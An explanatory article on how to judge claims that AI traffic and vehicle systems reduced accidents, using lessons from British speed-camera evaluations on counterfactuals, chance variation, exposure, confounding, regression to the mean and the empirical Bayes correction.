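# Judging claims that deployed AI systems reduced accidents

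## What it means to say that an AI system reduced accidents

Police forces, road authorities, haulage firms and robotaxi operators use artificial intelligence to prevent road accidents, and many of them publish the percentage of accidents they say they have prevented. These percentages are estimates of cause and effect. Road-safety researchers have spent decades working out how to make such estimates, mostly for speed cameras and rebuilt junctions, and most of what they learned applies to AI.

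Waycare, a traffic-software company, announced in 2018 that its crash predictions had cut primary crashes (those that do not follow from an earlier crash) by 17% along part of Interstate 15 in Las Vegas. Samsara (2025), which sells cameras and software to vehicle fleets, reported that crash rates fell by about 75% over 30 months in fleets that adopted its full set of AI safety tools. Waymo, the robotaxi company, states that its driverless cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026.

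Figures like these influence what gets built next. When Nevada used a federal grant to bring the Las Vegas software to five more sites, AASHTO Journal's *Nevada DOT Shares Grant for AI-based Traffic Project* presented the 17% figure as an established result.

### The number nobody can count

A system reduced accidents if fewer happened than would have happened without it. The number that would have happened without it is called the counterfactual. Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci (2017), in *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses*, describe the difficulty of knowing this number for New York City's street-safety programme. Officials can count the deaths on the roads they chose to treat, but not the deaths those roads would have had without treatment.

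Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, express the same point in notation. Let Y(1) be the number of collisions on a stretch of road with a camera and Y(0) the number without one. The camera's effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of the two terms is always unobserved because a road cannot both have and lack a camera at the same time. Researchers therefore estimate an average effect over many sites instead of the effect at a single site, and use sites without cameras to estimate the missing terms.

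Some simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on the stand-in. Call the accidents before the system B, the accidents after it A, and the counterfactual C. The drop in the record then splits into two parts:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The effect of an AI system on accidents is the difference between the number that happened with it and the number that would have happened without it. Any other change since before the system arrived would have happened anyway. Suppose a junction had 20 accidents in the year before a system arrived and 12 in the year after, a fall of 40%. The same record is consistent with very different effects. If the junction would have had 16 accidents without the system, the system cut accidents by 25%. If it would have had 12, the system had no effect. If it would have had 24, because traffic was growing, the system halved them.

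The three companies' claims differ in their baselines. For Las Vegas, "reduction" suggests a comparison with the same road at an earlier date, but neither Waycare's announcement nor the Nevada Highway Patrol's version of the claim in Insurance Journal gives a baseline. Samsara compares its customers with themselves in their first full month on its platform, so the baseline is not a period without the product. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where they operate. It reports 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The actual count comes from crash reports, while the expected count is calculated from police records and estimates of how far people drive.

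Companies do not always endorse a causal reading of their own claims. Samsara's press release says that AI-enabled fleets "reduce crash rates", but its full report says that the statistical exercise "is intended to show association, not causation".

The estimated effect also depends on what is removed when imagining the world without the system. In Las Vegas the software flagged a risky stretch of road, the transport commission then put warnings on electronic signs, and the Highway Patrol parked police cars where drivers would see them. If C is the road with none of this, A − C is the effect of the whole programme, including the police. To measure what the AI contributed, C has to be the same signs and patrol cars, placed by officers using their own judgement. The AI's contribution could be much smaller than the effect of the whole programme, and vendors rarely make clear which of the two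 their percentage measures. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that anyone comparing AI systems in use should treat the choice of comparator, and the conditions in which the system ran, as part of the claim.

### Chance

Accident counts vary from year to year even when nothing about a road changes. Suppose a junction averages four accidents a year, with constant traffic and constant risk. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k accidents in a year is λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!. With λ = 4, the junction will have six or more accidents in about 21% of years and two or fewer in about 24%. Accidents could therefore fall from six one year to two the next, a drop of 67%, with no change in risk.

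These swings are typically about the square root of the average count. That is 50% for a junction with four accidents a year, 10% for a road with 100 and about 3% for a city with 1,000. A percentage is therefore hard to judge without the counts. If the expected number of crashes on the Las Vegas stretch were 100 in each of two years, the second year would have at least 17 fewer crashes than the first by chance about one time in eight. If the expected number were 1,000 a year, a 17% fall would happen by chance less than one time in ten thousand. Waycare's announcement gives the percentage but not the counts.

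Waymo's figure holds up much better on this point, even though it rests on only about three serious crashes. A 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) around a count of 3 runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8. Against 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Even at the upper end of that range of counts, the 58 would have to be more than six times too high for the whole gap to disappear. The reasonable doubts about this claim therefore concern how Waymo estimated the 58 and how far off that estimate could plausibly be.

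### Counts, rates and exposure

Road-safety researchers call the amount of opportunity for accidents "exposure", and usually measure it in vehicles passing a point or miles driven. Dividing the number of accidents by exposure gives a rate, and the count and the rate can show different trends. Graham and colleagues note that Britain had about 1,800 fatal road accidents a year from 2010 to 2016 while traffic kept growing. Road safety therefore improved per mile driven, even though the count stayed about the same.

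The gap between count and rate is even wider for a growing robotaxi fleet, because total crashes can rise with mileage even if each car drives more safely every year. Lin and colleagues note that a raw incident count reflects both how a system behaves and how much people use it. Severe crashes are also rare, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in their rate.

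Exposure can also fall sharply during a trial. Nevada ran a follow-up to the Las Vegas pilot from October 2019 to December 2020, and the pandemic greatly reduced traffic during that period. According to Carey (2021), in *Nevada AI trial sees reduction in crashes and speeding*, Waycare concluded that it could not compare 2020 with 2019 "without skewing the results". If it had, it would have credited the software with the effects of the lockdown.

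### Before-after comparisons, comparison groups and confounders

A before-after comparison looks at the number of accidents at a site before and after a system's arrival. It assumes that the number would have stayed the same without the system. This comparison is easy to do, needs only the site's own records, and appears in most announcements.

The alternative is to estimate what would have happened anyway from places or vehicles without the system, known as a comparison group. Waycare did a version of this in the follow-up trial. Month by month, it compared crashes on the chosen corridors while patrols and warning signs were active with crashes on the same corridors while they were inactive, and reported an 18% reduction.

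A comparison group can also mislead when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both who gets the system and how many accidents happen. In the Nevada trial, the software was meant to pick the places and times with the highest risk, so the hours with patrols may have been more dangerous from the start. The 18% figure would then understate the benefit. But patrols may also have been scarcer on nights with bad weather or too few officers, which would make the figure overstate the benefit.

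Past collisions are a well-known confounder in studies of speed cameras. In Britain, the main condition for installing a fixed camera was a record of past collisions at the site, according to *Quantifying the causal effect of speed cameras on road traffic accidents* (2017). Sites with cameras therefore differed from sites without them before the cameras were switched on.

Graham and colleagues list what has to hold before untreated sites can fill the gap:

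- Among sites that look alike on everything the researchers measured, the choice of which ones got a camera must be unrelated to the collisions they would have had anyway.
- Sites of every kind must have had some chance of getting a camera and some chance of going without.
- The outcome at a site must depend on that site's own treatment. A camera that sends drivers down the next street breaks this condition, because the next street may be in the comparison group.

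Nobody can fully verify the first of these from data, because it concerns things the researchers did not measure. Evaluators can make it more believable by measuring more, or by choosing sites at random.

### Which systems these claims concern

Some AI systems are deployed in a place, such as a city or a stretch of road. Enforcement cameras use image recognition to spot drivers who are holding a phone, not wearing a seat belt or running a red light, and the threat of a fine is supposed to deter these offences. Prediction software such as Waycare's combines data from vehicles with the city's traffic data to estimate where and when a crash is likely, so that agencies can get there beforehand. Adaptive traffic signals adjust their timing to the traffic they detect. Cities mostly buy these signals to cut delays, and fewer accidents tend to be mentioned as an additional benefit.

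Other systems are installed in the vehicle. In-cab cameras like those Samsara sells monitor the road and the driver, sound an alert at signs of drowsiness, phone use or tailgating, and select incidents for later coaching. Driver assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, brake or steer when needed, while a person remains responsible for the driving. Driverless cars do all the driving.

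When a system acts on a place, its effect is measured by accident counts there, so the main worry is how somebody chose the place. When a system is in a vehicle, the measure is crashes per mile, and the main worry is which drivers and roads make up the miles. The available data also differ. Lin and colleagues point out that the US road-safety regulator requires crash reports from operators of driverless cars and of "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. These reports are useful, but they don't include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

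Except for driverless cars, all these systems also depend on how people respond to them. A prediction prevents accidents only if patrols act on it, so a result from one police force or trucking company may not carry over to another that uses the same software.

### What happened to the same claims about speed cameras

Britain began using speed cameras for enforcement in 1992 and introduced them faster between 2001 and 2005, according to Richard Allsop of University College London. Slides published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental transport body, show 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured. The same slides raise the problem of regression to the mean, the tendency of a count that was unusually high by chance to be closer to its long-run average next time. Elvik (2017), a Norwegian road-safety researcher, writes that the importance of this problem was not fully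 understood until about 1980, and suspects that much of what the field believed at that time rested on studies that ignored it.

Allsop later analysed 551 cameras, allowing for regression to the mean and the general decline in collisions. Injury collisions near the cameras fell by 14% on average, but at 21 sites they rose enough to justify an investigation, according to the RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019). Deaths and serious injuries fell by about a quarter, according to Road Safety GB's *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras*. The 42% may come from different cameras, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. In 2010 Allsop had estimated that cameras prevented about 800 deaths and serious injuries a year in Britain, but he later accepted that this was too high, according to the RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives*.

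In the wider literature, Graham and colleagues found estimates ranging from no effect to a 55% reduction. They attribute some of this variation to real differences between places and some to the choice of method. Using a method designed to deal with confounding, they estimated a 15% reduction for England, close to Allsop's 14% for injury collisions. So cameras seem to work, but their effect seems to be much smaller than the highest estimates.

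Blackspots are junctions or short stretches of road that authorities single out for their high number of accidents. Elvik pooled 36 before-and-after studies of blackspot treatment. According to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, an evaluation of Belgian road works, the studies without controls showed accidents falling by 50% to 90%. The more confounders a study controlled for, the smaller the fall, and the studies with the fullest controls showed no significant effect.

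The effect of fixed speed cameras on collisions was still disputed in 2014. Forster (2014), in *Are the safety benefits of fixed speed cameras real, or imaginary?*, reported on an analysis that found no evidence that fixed cameras had reduced collisions in the Thames Valley, and on the objection of the cameras' former operations manager that its method was badly flawed. Forster also observed that the organisations running cameras had long quoted large reductions and rarely adjusted them for regression to the mean. Similarly, the company or agency that publishes an accident reduction figure for an AI system today usually sells or runs that system.

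The precedent fits some AI systems better than others. Enforcement cameras and crash-prediction software are used in places somebody judged dangerous, so the older methods apply almost unchanged. Robotaxis are not deployed to target junctions that had an unusually bad year for crashes, so for Waymo, regression to the mean matters less than the choice of human drivers to compare with. For that comparison, Waymo draws on another branch of the same field, the studies of how electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking affected crash rates once they were in ordinary cars.

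## Why accidents fall at dangerous sites even when nothing is done

Authorities tend to put cameras, patrols and new software where many accidents have happened lately. Such a site is usually dangerous and has also had a run of bad luck, which probably won't continue next year even though the danger will. Its accident count therefore tends to fall whether or not anyone acts, an effect called regression to the mean.

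Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data*, explains this fall with an example from golf. The ten players leading the Open after two rounds typically take about four more strokes per round in the last two. Their skill hasn't changed, but luck helped put them at the top, and there is no reason to expect it to last.

### How big the fall is

Suppose a region has 1,000 junctions, and nothing about any of them changes from one period to the next. Each junction has a true accident rate m, which nobody can observe. The observed accident count in each period follows a Poisson distribution with average m.

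The true rates differ from junction to junction. Researchers usually assume that they follow a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail of high values. The curve is determined by its mean and its "shape", a number that is larger when the sites are more alike. With a mean of 2 accidents per period and a shape of 2, the curve is m · e^(−m), where m is a junction's true rate.

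A junction with true rate m has x accidents with probability m^x · e^(−m) / x!. By Bayes' rule, the true rates of the junctions that had x accidents follow a curve proportional to this probability times m · e^(−m), the curve for all junctions. The result is proportional to m^(x+1) · e^(−2m), another gamma distribution, with mean (x + 2)/2. Because nothing changes, those junctions should also average (x + 2)/2 accidents next time. Junctions that had six accidents should average four, and junctions that had none should average one.

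Adding up the same product over all values of m gives the share of junctions that record x accidents, which is (x + 1)/2^(x+2). About 62 of the 1,000 junctions record six or more accidents in the first period. They average 7.25 accidents in that period and (7.25 + 2)/2 = 4.6 in the second, a fall of 36% with no treatment. The region still has about 2,000 accidents in each period, because accidents at the quietest junctions rise by as much as they fall at the others.

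An authority that picked those 62 junctions chose well, because their true rate averages 4.6, more than twice the region's. But using 7.25 as the counterfactual would be a mistake.

For any mean μ and shape k, the expected count next time is a weighted average:

w · μ + (1 − w) · x, where w = k/(k + μ)

So the count falls by a fraction w of the gap between the site's record and the average. The table shows how the fall changes with the threshold for choosing sites, the length of the period and the spread of true risk.

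| Sites chosen | Number out of 1,000 | Average recorded | Average next time | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more accidents | 312 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 27% |
| 6 or more | 62 | 7.25 | 4.6 | 36% |
| 10 or more | 6 | 11.2 | 6.6 | 41% |
| 15 or more, in a period three times as long | 63 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 17% |
| 5 or more, with true rates half as spread out (shape 8) | 73 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 52% |

A stricter threshold for calling a site dangerous selects sites with more extreme bad luck. Luck evens out more over a longer period, which is why the Federal Highway Administration advises American road agencies to average the latest three to five years of crashes, provided the site has not changed. If sites hardly differ in true risk, an unusually high count is mostly bad luck, so nearly all of the excess later disappears.

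This happens on real roads too. National Academies Press' *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* tabulates crashes involving wildlife on 3,699 one-mile stretches of road in Utah that stayed largely unaltered from 1995 to 2000. The average stretch had 0.281 crashes a year in the first three years and 0.279 in the next three. But crashes fell by 14% on the stretches that had three or more in the first three years, and the 2,763 stretches with none in those years had 431 in the next three.

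The same calculation gives a fall of 19% for roads in North Carolina and 45% for roads in California, even though crashes on the Californian roads as a whole rose by 14%. The Californian stretches averaged only about 0.11 crashes in three years, so three crashes was an extreme count there, and probably due in large part to luck.

The gamma curve is only a convenience, as Maher acknowledges in *Modelling Road Accidents*, an article for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. In *The sensitivity of estimates of regression to the mean*, Maher and Mountain (2009) tried other curves on several real data sets, including one from a major study of speed cameras, and found that in some cases the estimated size of regression to the mean depended heavily on the curve. Regression to the mean happens whichever curve is right, but an estimate of its size depends partly on an assumption about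 true rates, which nobody can observe.

### Britain's speed cameras

Britain's speed camera programme met most of the conditions for a large fall in accidents even without cameras: it used a threshold to choose sites, the sites were short stretches of road, and accidents were rare. Guidelines in force in 2004 required a new site to have had at least 8 injury accidents per kilometre in the previous three years, including at least 4 fatal or serious ones (Mountain, Hirst and Maher 2004, *Costing lives or saving lives*). The official evaluators then compared accidents after installation with a baseline, usually the three years before the camera started work. The years used to choose the site often overlapped substantially with that baseline (Allsop 2010, *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*). Bad luck that helped a site qualify for a camera therefore also raised its baseline, which made the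 camera look more effective.

The first evaluations did not correct for this. One, covering about 600 cameras over two years, reported 35% fewer people killed or seriously injured. The next reported 40%, a figure a minister repeated to Parliament in June 2004 (Hansard, 2004).

The Department for Transport published the four-year evaluation in December 2005. It covered more than 4,100 sites run by 38 local partnerships of police, highway authorities and courts. It reported 22% fewer injury collisions and a 42% fall in deaths and serious injuries, which is the figure on the International Transport Forum's slides. Local Transport Today's *Cameras 'do save lives'* (2010) reports that the researchers conceded both figures included some regression to the mean. They had allowed for the national downward trend and for the seasons, but not for how the partnerships chose the sites.

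In Appendix H of the evaluation, Linda Mountain and Mike Maher estimated the missing correction using the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own accident record with the number of accidents predicted for similar roads. Partnerships supplied the necessary data for only 216 urban and 101 rural sites. The correction covers only the urban sites because the available prediction models did not suit the rural ones.

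At those urban sites, fatal and serious collisions fell by 54.5%. Without cameras they would have fallen by 44.1%, according to figures quoted in *UK: Government Study Admits Camera Benefits Overstated* by TheNewspaper.com, a website that regularly reports opposition to traffic cameras. So for every 100 collisions in the baseline period, 45.5 happened with cameras and about 56 would have been expected without them. The cameras prevented about 10 of the 56, or 19%. An estimate that allowed only for the trend had put the reduction at about 50%.

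TheNewspaper.com presented this as a benefit overstated "by a factor of five", since 44.1 is about four-fifths of 54.5. But the 44.1% includes the national trend, which the official headline figure had already removed. The fair comparison is 50% against 19%, an overstatement by a factor of about two and a half.

In September 2008, the University of Liverpool announced in *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) that accidents had fallen by 19% after allowing for regression to the mean, compared with 50% without it. This is almost certainly not a second study confirming Appendix H, because the figures match and Mountain, the researcher behind the announcement, also co-wrote Appendix H. The announcement refers to "accidents", but in Appendix H the figures of about 50% and 19% apply to fatal and serious collisions. Connor (2008) reported in *Speed cameras 'do not save as many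 lives as claimed'* that Mountain said at a science festival that week that sticking a photo of a camera on a road map at the worst sites would also appear to reduce accidents.

For injury collisions of all severities, the correction in Appendix H was much smaller, reducing the estimated fall from 19% to 17% at fixed cameras and from 26% to 19% at mobile ones. Mountain and colleagues had found the same pattern in their earlier study of 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Correcting for regression to the mean reduced the estimated fall in all injury accidents only from 30% to 25%, but it reduced the fall in fatal and serious accidents from 29% to 11%, which was no longer statistically significant. The sites averaged 15.9 injury accidents per kilometre in three years, of which only 2.7 were fatal or serious. The rarer the accident, the more a high count is due to chance, so the correction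 matters most for the severe accidents that people most want to prevent.

### How far to correct

Allsop thought that Appendix H probably corrected too much. The 216 sites were unrepresentative, because two-thirds of the fixed cameras among them were in Staffordshire, where the main analysis had found a slight rise in deaths and serious injuries. Mountain and Maher also assumed that the sites would return to the average for roads in six counties that had similar traffic, length and number of minor junctions. Allsop doubted that this was the right average. Camera sites also had to have a history of speed-related collisions, and local engineers and police officers had picked them from a longer list of candidates, so they were probably more dangerous than ordinary roads with the same traffic.

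In the model above, raising the average from 2 accidents to 3 cuts the expected fall at a site with 6 accidents from 33% to 20%. Allsop quotes an analyst on the difficulty of choosing the right average: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!"

One of two checks that don't need such an average uses figures from the three years before the baseline period, which some partnerships could supply. Four partnerships had these figures for the most serious accidents, which totalled 757 before the baseline period and 910 during it. If these accidents had followed the national downward trend, the baseline total would have been about 681, so about 25% of the 910 was excess. Some of the excess may not be luck, since officials may have picked roads that really were getting worse.

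The other check estimates the fall in casualties from the measured fall in speed, since deaths and serious injuries vary roughly with the cube of average traffic speed. This estimate probably understates the effect, because partnerships put cameras where speed was causing collisions.

The table gives the percentage fall in people killed or seriously injured at each type of site, as calculated by Allsop.

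| Type of site | Allowing for trend and season only | Also removing the 25% excess | Implied by the fall in speed | Allsop's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, urban | 47% | 29% | 41% | 35–40% |
| Fixed, rural | 62% | 50% | 22% | 30–50% |
| Mobile, urban | 35% | 13% | 10% | 15–30% |
| Mobile, rural | 34% | 12% | 6% | 15–30% |

For mobile cameras, both checks suggest that most of the apparent benefit would have happened anyway. Fixed cameras keep a substantial effect under either check, and average speeds there fell by 5.3 mph, compared with little more than 1 mph at mobile sites. Allsop judges the effect of mobile cameras to be larger than either check suggests, arguing that the estimates from both Appendix H and the speed calculation are too low. That argument is reasonable but hard to test.

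Official bodies were slow to act on this. Scotland's annual bulletin on more than 400 camera sites started in 2010, five years after Appendix H, and at first did not adjust for trend or regression to the mean, according to a report published by Transport Scotland. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) found some evidence of regression to the mean in collisions at mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire and York.

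### When software picks the sites

The same problem arises when AI predicts risk instead of just counting past accidents. Suppose an ideal program chose among the 1,000 junctions using the correct formula, which predicts (x + 2)/2 accidents for a junction that recorded x. This ranks the junctions in the same order as x does, so the program would pick the same 62 junctions, and accidents there would fall by the same 36%. Its forecast of 4.6 would be correct on average. The error comes when somebody compares 4.6 with the recorded average of 7.25 and credits the program with the difference.

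Real software also uses other information, such as traffic and weather, most of which is unrelated to a junction's past luck. The more a ranking depends on such information, the smaller the regression to the mean. If the software ignored past accidents, and nobody had used them to choose the area where it worked, lucky and unlucky records would roughly balance out among the chosen sites. Evaluators therefore need to know how heavily the ranking depends on recent accident counts and what period those counts cover.

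The problem also affects systems that pick people instead of places. If a haulage firm coaches the drivers whose cameras recorded the most alerts last month, those drivers will usually have fewer alerts next month, even if the coaching has no effect.

### The Las Vegas pilot

Waycare's pilot in Las Vegas has features that could produce regression to the mean. The platform combined historical and real-time data, according to ITS International's *Nevada pilot program aims to reduce road crashes, traffic congestion* (2017). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI-based Traffic Management Pilot Program Implemented Near Las Vegas* (2020) describes the software as a response to crashes at places with above-average crash rates. But it is unclear whether the agencies chose the road because of its crash record, or which years they looked at.

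The 17% result covers northbound Interstate 15 between Charleston Boulevard and Russell Road, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas uses artificial intelligence to reduce I-15 crashes*. Equipment World's *Nevada transportation agencies partner with Waycare on traffic crash prevention platform* reports that the pilot corridors also included part of US-95 when the agencies launched the project. The announcement of the 17% gives no result for US-95, and the Review-Journal lists a stretch of that road among the places for later expansion. Perhaps work there started late. The missing result matters because choosing which result to publish can also make luck look like success. If two roads each average 100 crashes a year and nothing changes, the better of the two will show a fall of about 8% on average.

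Waycare reports that 91% of drivers going faster than 65 mph slowed to below 65 in the areas with warning signs and patrols during the year-long pilot. This is useful evidence that the measures affected driving, because regression to the mean in crash counts cannot explain it. But most people slow down when they see a police car, and the figure does not show how far down the road the effect lasted. It also does not show the change in average speed, which is needed for the calculation used for British cameras.

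Besides leaving out the baseline and the crash counts, Waycare's announcement does not give the reason for choosing the stretch, though it refers readers to a full report on the company's website. If the 17% compares the pilot with an earlier period on the same road, the possible size of the regression depends on exactly these things:

- Suppose similar stretches average 100 crashes a year and this one had 150 in the year before the pilot. If true risk varies as much as in the 1,000 junctions, with a shape of 2, regression to the mean would reduce crashes by less than 1%.
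- If similar stretches are much more alike, with true rates typically within about 20% of their average (a shape of 25), the fall would be 7%.
- If they are that alike but average only 20 crashes a year, and this one had 30, the fall would be about 19%, which is more than Waycare reported.

The Review-Journal calls I-15 the city's busiest roadway, so if Waycare counted every primary crash on the whole stretch, the larger counts seem more likely and regression to the mean probably explains only a small part of the 17%. If Waycare counted only crashes at the spots the software flagged, the counts could be small and regression could explain all of the 17%.

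In a follow-up project in October 2019, the agencies set up five more patrol sites, with raised platforms for police cars, on corridors the software had identified as high-risk, according to Roads & Bridges' *Leveraging technology to improve roadway and work zone safety in Nevada*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in 2021 that one of the three corridors in the published results was northbound I-15 near Russell Road, which is at one end of the original pilot stretch. A place that still ranks as dangerous two years later probably is dangerous, unless the software was still relying on the same crash records.

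The follow-up compared times with and without patrols on the same corridors, so any bad luck that got a corridor chosen is not part of the comparison. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to have produced the 18% reduction, although confounding could have. The follow-up result makes it somewhat less likely that the original 17% reduction was mostly regression.

Yearly crash counts for the stretch, going back well before the pilot, would be the most direct way to judge the size of regression to the mean. It would be small if crashes had been at the same high level for many years, but could be large if they had jumped in the year or two before the agencies chose the road. The record may have to be long, because Maher found that fatal and serious collisions at 497 fixed speed camera sites in London were already unusually high up to six years before installation.

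Knowing when the agencies chose the stretch would also help, because crashes between then and the start of the pilot cannot have influenced the choice. According to an exchange in Understanding Uncertainty's *Speed cameras, regression-to-the-mean, and the Daily Mail (again)*, Allsop has applied this reasoning to British cameras, where earlier research found appreciably fewer collisions in the months between choosing a site and installing the camera than in the years just before. If crashes on I-15 were already falling before the first patrol went out, the 17% includes some regression. If they stayed high until the patrols began, something other than regression must explain most of the fall.

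## Correcting for the choice of sites: the empirical Bayes method and its rivals

The empirical Bayes method has been the standard correction for the choice of sites since the 1980s. Mountain and Maher applied it to British speed cameras. It is called empirical because the analyst's expectation for a site comes from data on other sites.

### The method step by step

Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, a report for Transport Scotland on its speed cameras, works through the example of an imaginary site, 3.3 km of rural road carrying 7,312 vehicles a day. The site had 8 injury accidents in the three years before it got a camera (2000 to 2002) and 10 in eight years with the camera (2004 to 2011).

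The analyst begins with an accident prediction model, fitted to untreated sites of the same kind. Maher uses the one from Appendix H of the British evaluation:

μ = 0.76 · a · T · L · q^0.626 · e^(0.083 · n/L)

Here μ is the expected number of injury accidents, T the number of years, L the length in kilometres, q the traffic in millions of vehicles a year and n the number of minor junctions. The constant a is 0.913 for urban roads and 0.440 for rural ones, and 0.76 adjusts an older model to the accident levels of 2000. Because q is raised to the power of 0.626, doubling the traffic raises expected accidents by only 54%. With no minor junctions, the formula gives 6.12 expected accidents in three years for Maher's site.

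The next step is to calculate the weight on the prediction. Accident counts at untreated sites vary around the predictions more than they would by chance alone. This excess, called overdispersion, reflects real differences between sites that the equation misses, such as a bad bend. If chance were the only cause, the variance of the counts at sites with prediction μ would be μ. With overdispersion it is μ + μ²/k, and the analyst estimates the shape k from the data. The weight is k/(k + μ), as for the 1,000 junctions, except that each site now has its own μ. In this model k is 1.92, so the weight on a prediction of 6.12 is 1.92/(1.92 + 6.12) = 0.24.

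The estimate for the site is then 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8 = 7.55 accidents, slightly below the 8 on record.

The analyst then projects this number forward. Injury accidents were falling across Scotland, so Maher expresses each year's national total as a fraction of the 1997 total. The fractions add up to 2.65 for the three years before the camera and 5.82 for the eight years after it, a ratio of 2.19. Without the camera, the site should have had 7.55 × 2.19 = 16.5 accidents. It had 10, which is 39.5% fewer. Using the recorded 8 instead of 7.55 would have given a reduction of 43%.

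The last step is to work out the uncertainty. Because accident counts vary by chance, a count of 10 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 5 to 18, so this site alone is weak evidence that the camera had any effect. Analysts therefore add up the expected and observed accidents over many sites before comparing them.

Suppose a city in the example of 1,000 junctions installs an AI system at the 62 that had six or more accidents. These junctions had 450 accidents in the period before installation, and their weighted averages add up to 287. If accidents across the region fell by 10% between the two periods, the expected number without the system is 258. Suppose the junctions have 230 accidents after installation.

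A before-after comparison gives a fall from 450 to 230, or 49%. The corrected fall is from 258 to 230, or 11%.

Even the 11% is uncertain. A count of 230 typically varies by about 15 through chance, and the 258 is uncertain by about 11 because each junction's true rate is an estimate. Together these uncertainties give a 95% interval from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 3%, so the data are consistent with the system having no effect. With four times as many junctions and the same 11%, the interval would run from a fall of about 4% to one of about 18%. The 49% that a city might advertise is far outside the range its data support.

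### Where the method goes wrong

A prediction model built from the wrong kind of site gives the wrong correction. In the example, the model predicts 2 accidents for an ordinary junction. If the right figure for junctions like these were 3, with the same shape, the expected number would be 310 and the system would have cut accidents by 26%. If it were 1.5, the expected number would be 221 and accidents would have risen by 4%. This is why Allsop and Appendix H disagreed over which roads to use as the standard for camera sites.

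A study of mobile cameras at 56 sites in the Northumbria Police area, in north-east England, shows how much the choice of sites can affect the result. Robinson's *An Investigation into the Effect of Regression to the Mean*, a student project at Newcastle University, reanalysed the data using a model fitted to 67 sites without cameras. In the two years before the cameras were introduced, the sites without cameras averaged 4.3 casualties and the camera sites averaged 7.8. One camera site had 20 casualties in that period, but the model predicted 1.6. With 61% of the weight on the prediction and the rest on the observed count, the corrected figure was 8.8. The site had no casualties afterwards, so the estimated reduction due to the camera is about 9 casualties instead of 20.

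The 56 sites had 436 casualties before the cameras and 298 after, a fall of 32%. The corrected figure for the earlier period was 323, which reduces the fall to 8%, before any allowance for the general trend.

Robinson tested whether the 67 sites were a fair basis for comparison by randomly shuffling the labels "camera" and "no camera" 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. For average speed, they did so about 8% of the time. No characteristic fell below the usual 5% threshold, and Robinson concluded that the groups were interchangeable. That conclusion is too strong, because the test could easily miss a real difference with so few sites and covers only measured characteristics. If officials chose the camera sites partly for dangers that are missing from the data, the model's predictions for those sites are too low, and the cameras had a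 larger effect than estimated.

The model's coefficients shouldn't be read as causal effects. For example, it predicts fewer casualties on roads with higher average speeds, probably because fast roads differ in other ways, such as having fewer pedestrians. That is fine for prediction, but read causally, the coefficient would imply that slowing drivers down increases casualties.

The standard method also wrongly treats the model's coefficients and its k as exactly known, although they are estimated from a limited sample. Fawcett and Thorpe (2013), in *Mobile safety cameras*, analysed the same 56 sites with a fully Bayesian method, which gives each of these quantities a range of plausible values and carries the ranges through to the result. They found that the empirical Bayes method overstates the precision of its estimates. Robinson likewise found wider uncertainty with the fully Bayesian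 method at all but two of the sites.

The correction can change substantially with the value of k. Robinson's best estimate of k was about 2.5, but the full analysis gave a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.0. At the site with 20 casualties, if the prediction stays at 1.6, moving from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the weight on the model from 42% to 71% and lowers the corrected figure from about 12 casualties to about 7. Even before allowing for this uncertainty, the apparent reduction of 25 casualties across all the sites is not much larger than the typical chance variation in a count of 298, which is about 17.

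One crash can injure several people, so casualty counts fluctuate more than collision counts. The method assumes Poisson variation, so it will count some of this extra fluctuation as lasting differences between sites. The estimated k will then be too small, the site's own record will get too much weight, and the analyst will correct too little for regression to the mean.

### North Yorkshire

Statisticians at Newcastle University recently applied the method to mobile cameras for the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, and their work appears in its *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). They studied 50 of the area's more than 800 camera sites, chosen because they had enough data, and dropped one with no recorded collisions. They counted casualties within 500 metres of each site in the five years before the camera vans started visiting and in the first five years afterwards.

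Collision records went back to 2000, so the team didn't need separate control sites. They fitted the prediction model to data from the same sites in the years before the five-year baseline, using road class, local authority, urban or rural location, and calendar year. This avoids the problem of dissimilar control sites in Northumbria.

Casualties fell from 339 to 209, or 38%. Regression to the mean accounted for less than one casualty of that drop and the general trend for about nine. After correcting for both, the team credited the cameras with preventing about 120 casualties, a reduction of 36%.

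Both deductions are surprisingly small. The first may be small partly because authorities chose some of the sites in response to residents' complaints, not casualties, so the casualty counts at those sites were less likely to be high by chance. But the method also changed the records very little. It reduced the figure for a site on the A61 only from 33 casualties to 31.9, so the model must have received little weight, as one would expect if using casualties had made k too small.

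The trend is the more serious problem. In the team's model, casualties at these sites were falling by about 3.6% a year, and the midpoints of the before and after periods are at least five years apart. At that rate, casualties would have fallen by about 17% over five years without cameras. But the team estimated the trend separately for each site, often from a handful of casualties, and deducted less than 3% in total, roughly one year's worth. Deducting the full five years would lower the expected number of casualties to about 281 and the cameras' share of the fall from 36% to about 26%. The true rate of decline could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 7% a year, so the 26% is rough too.

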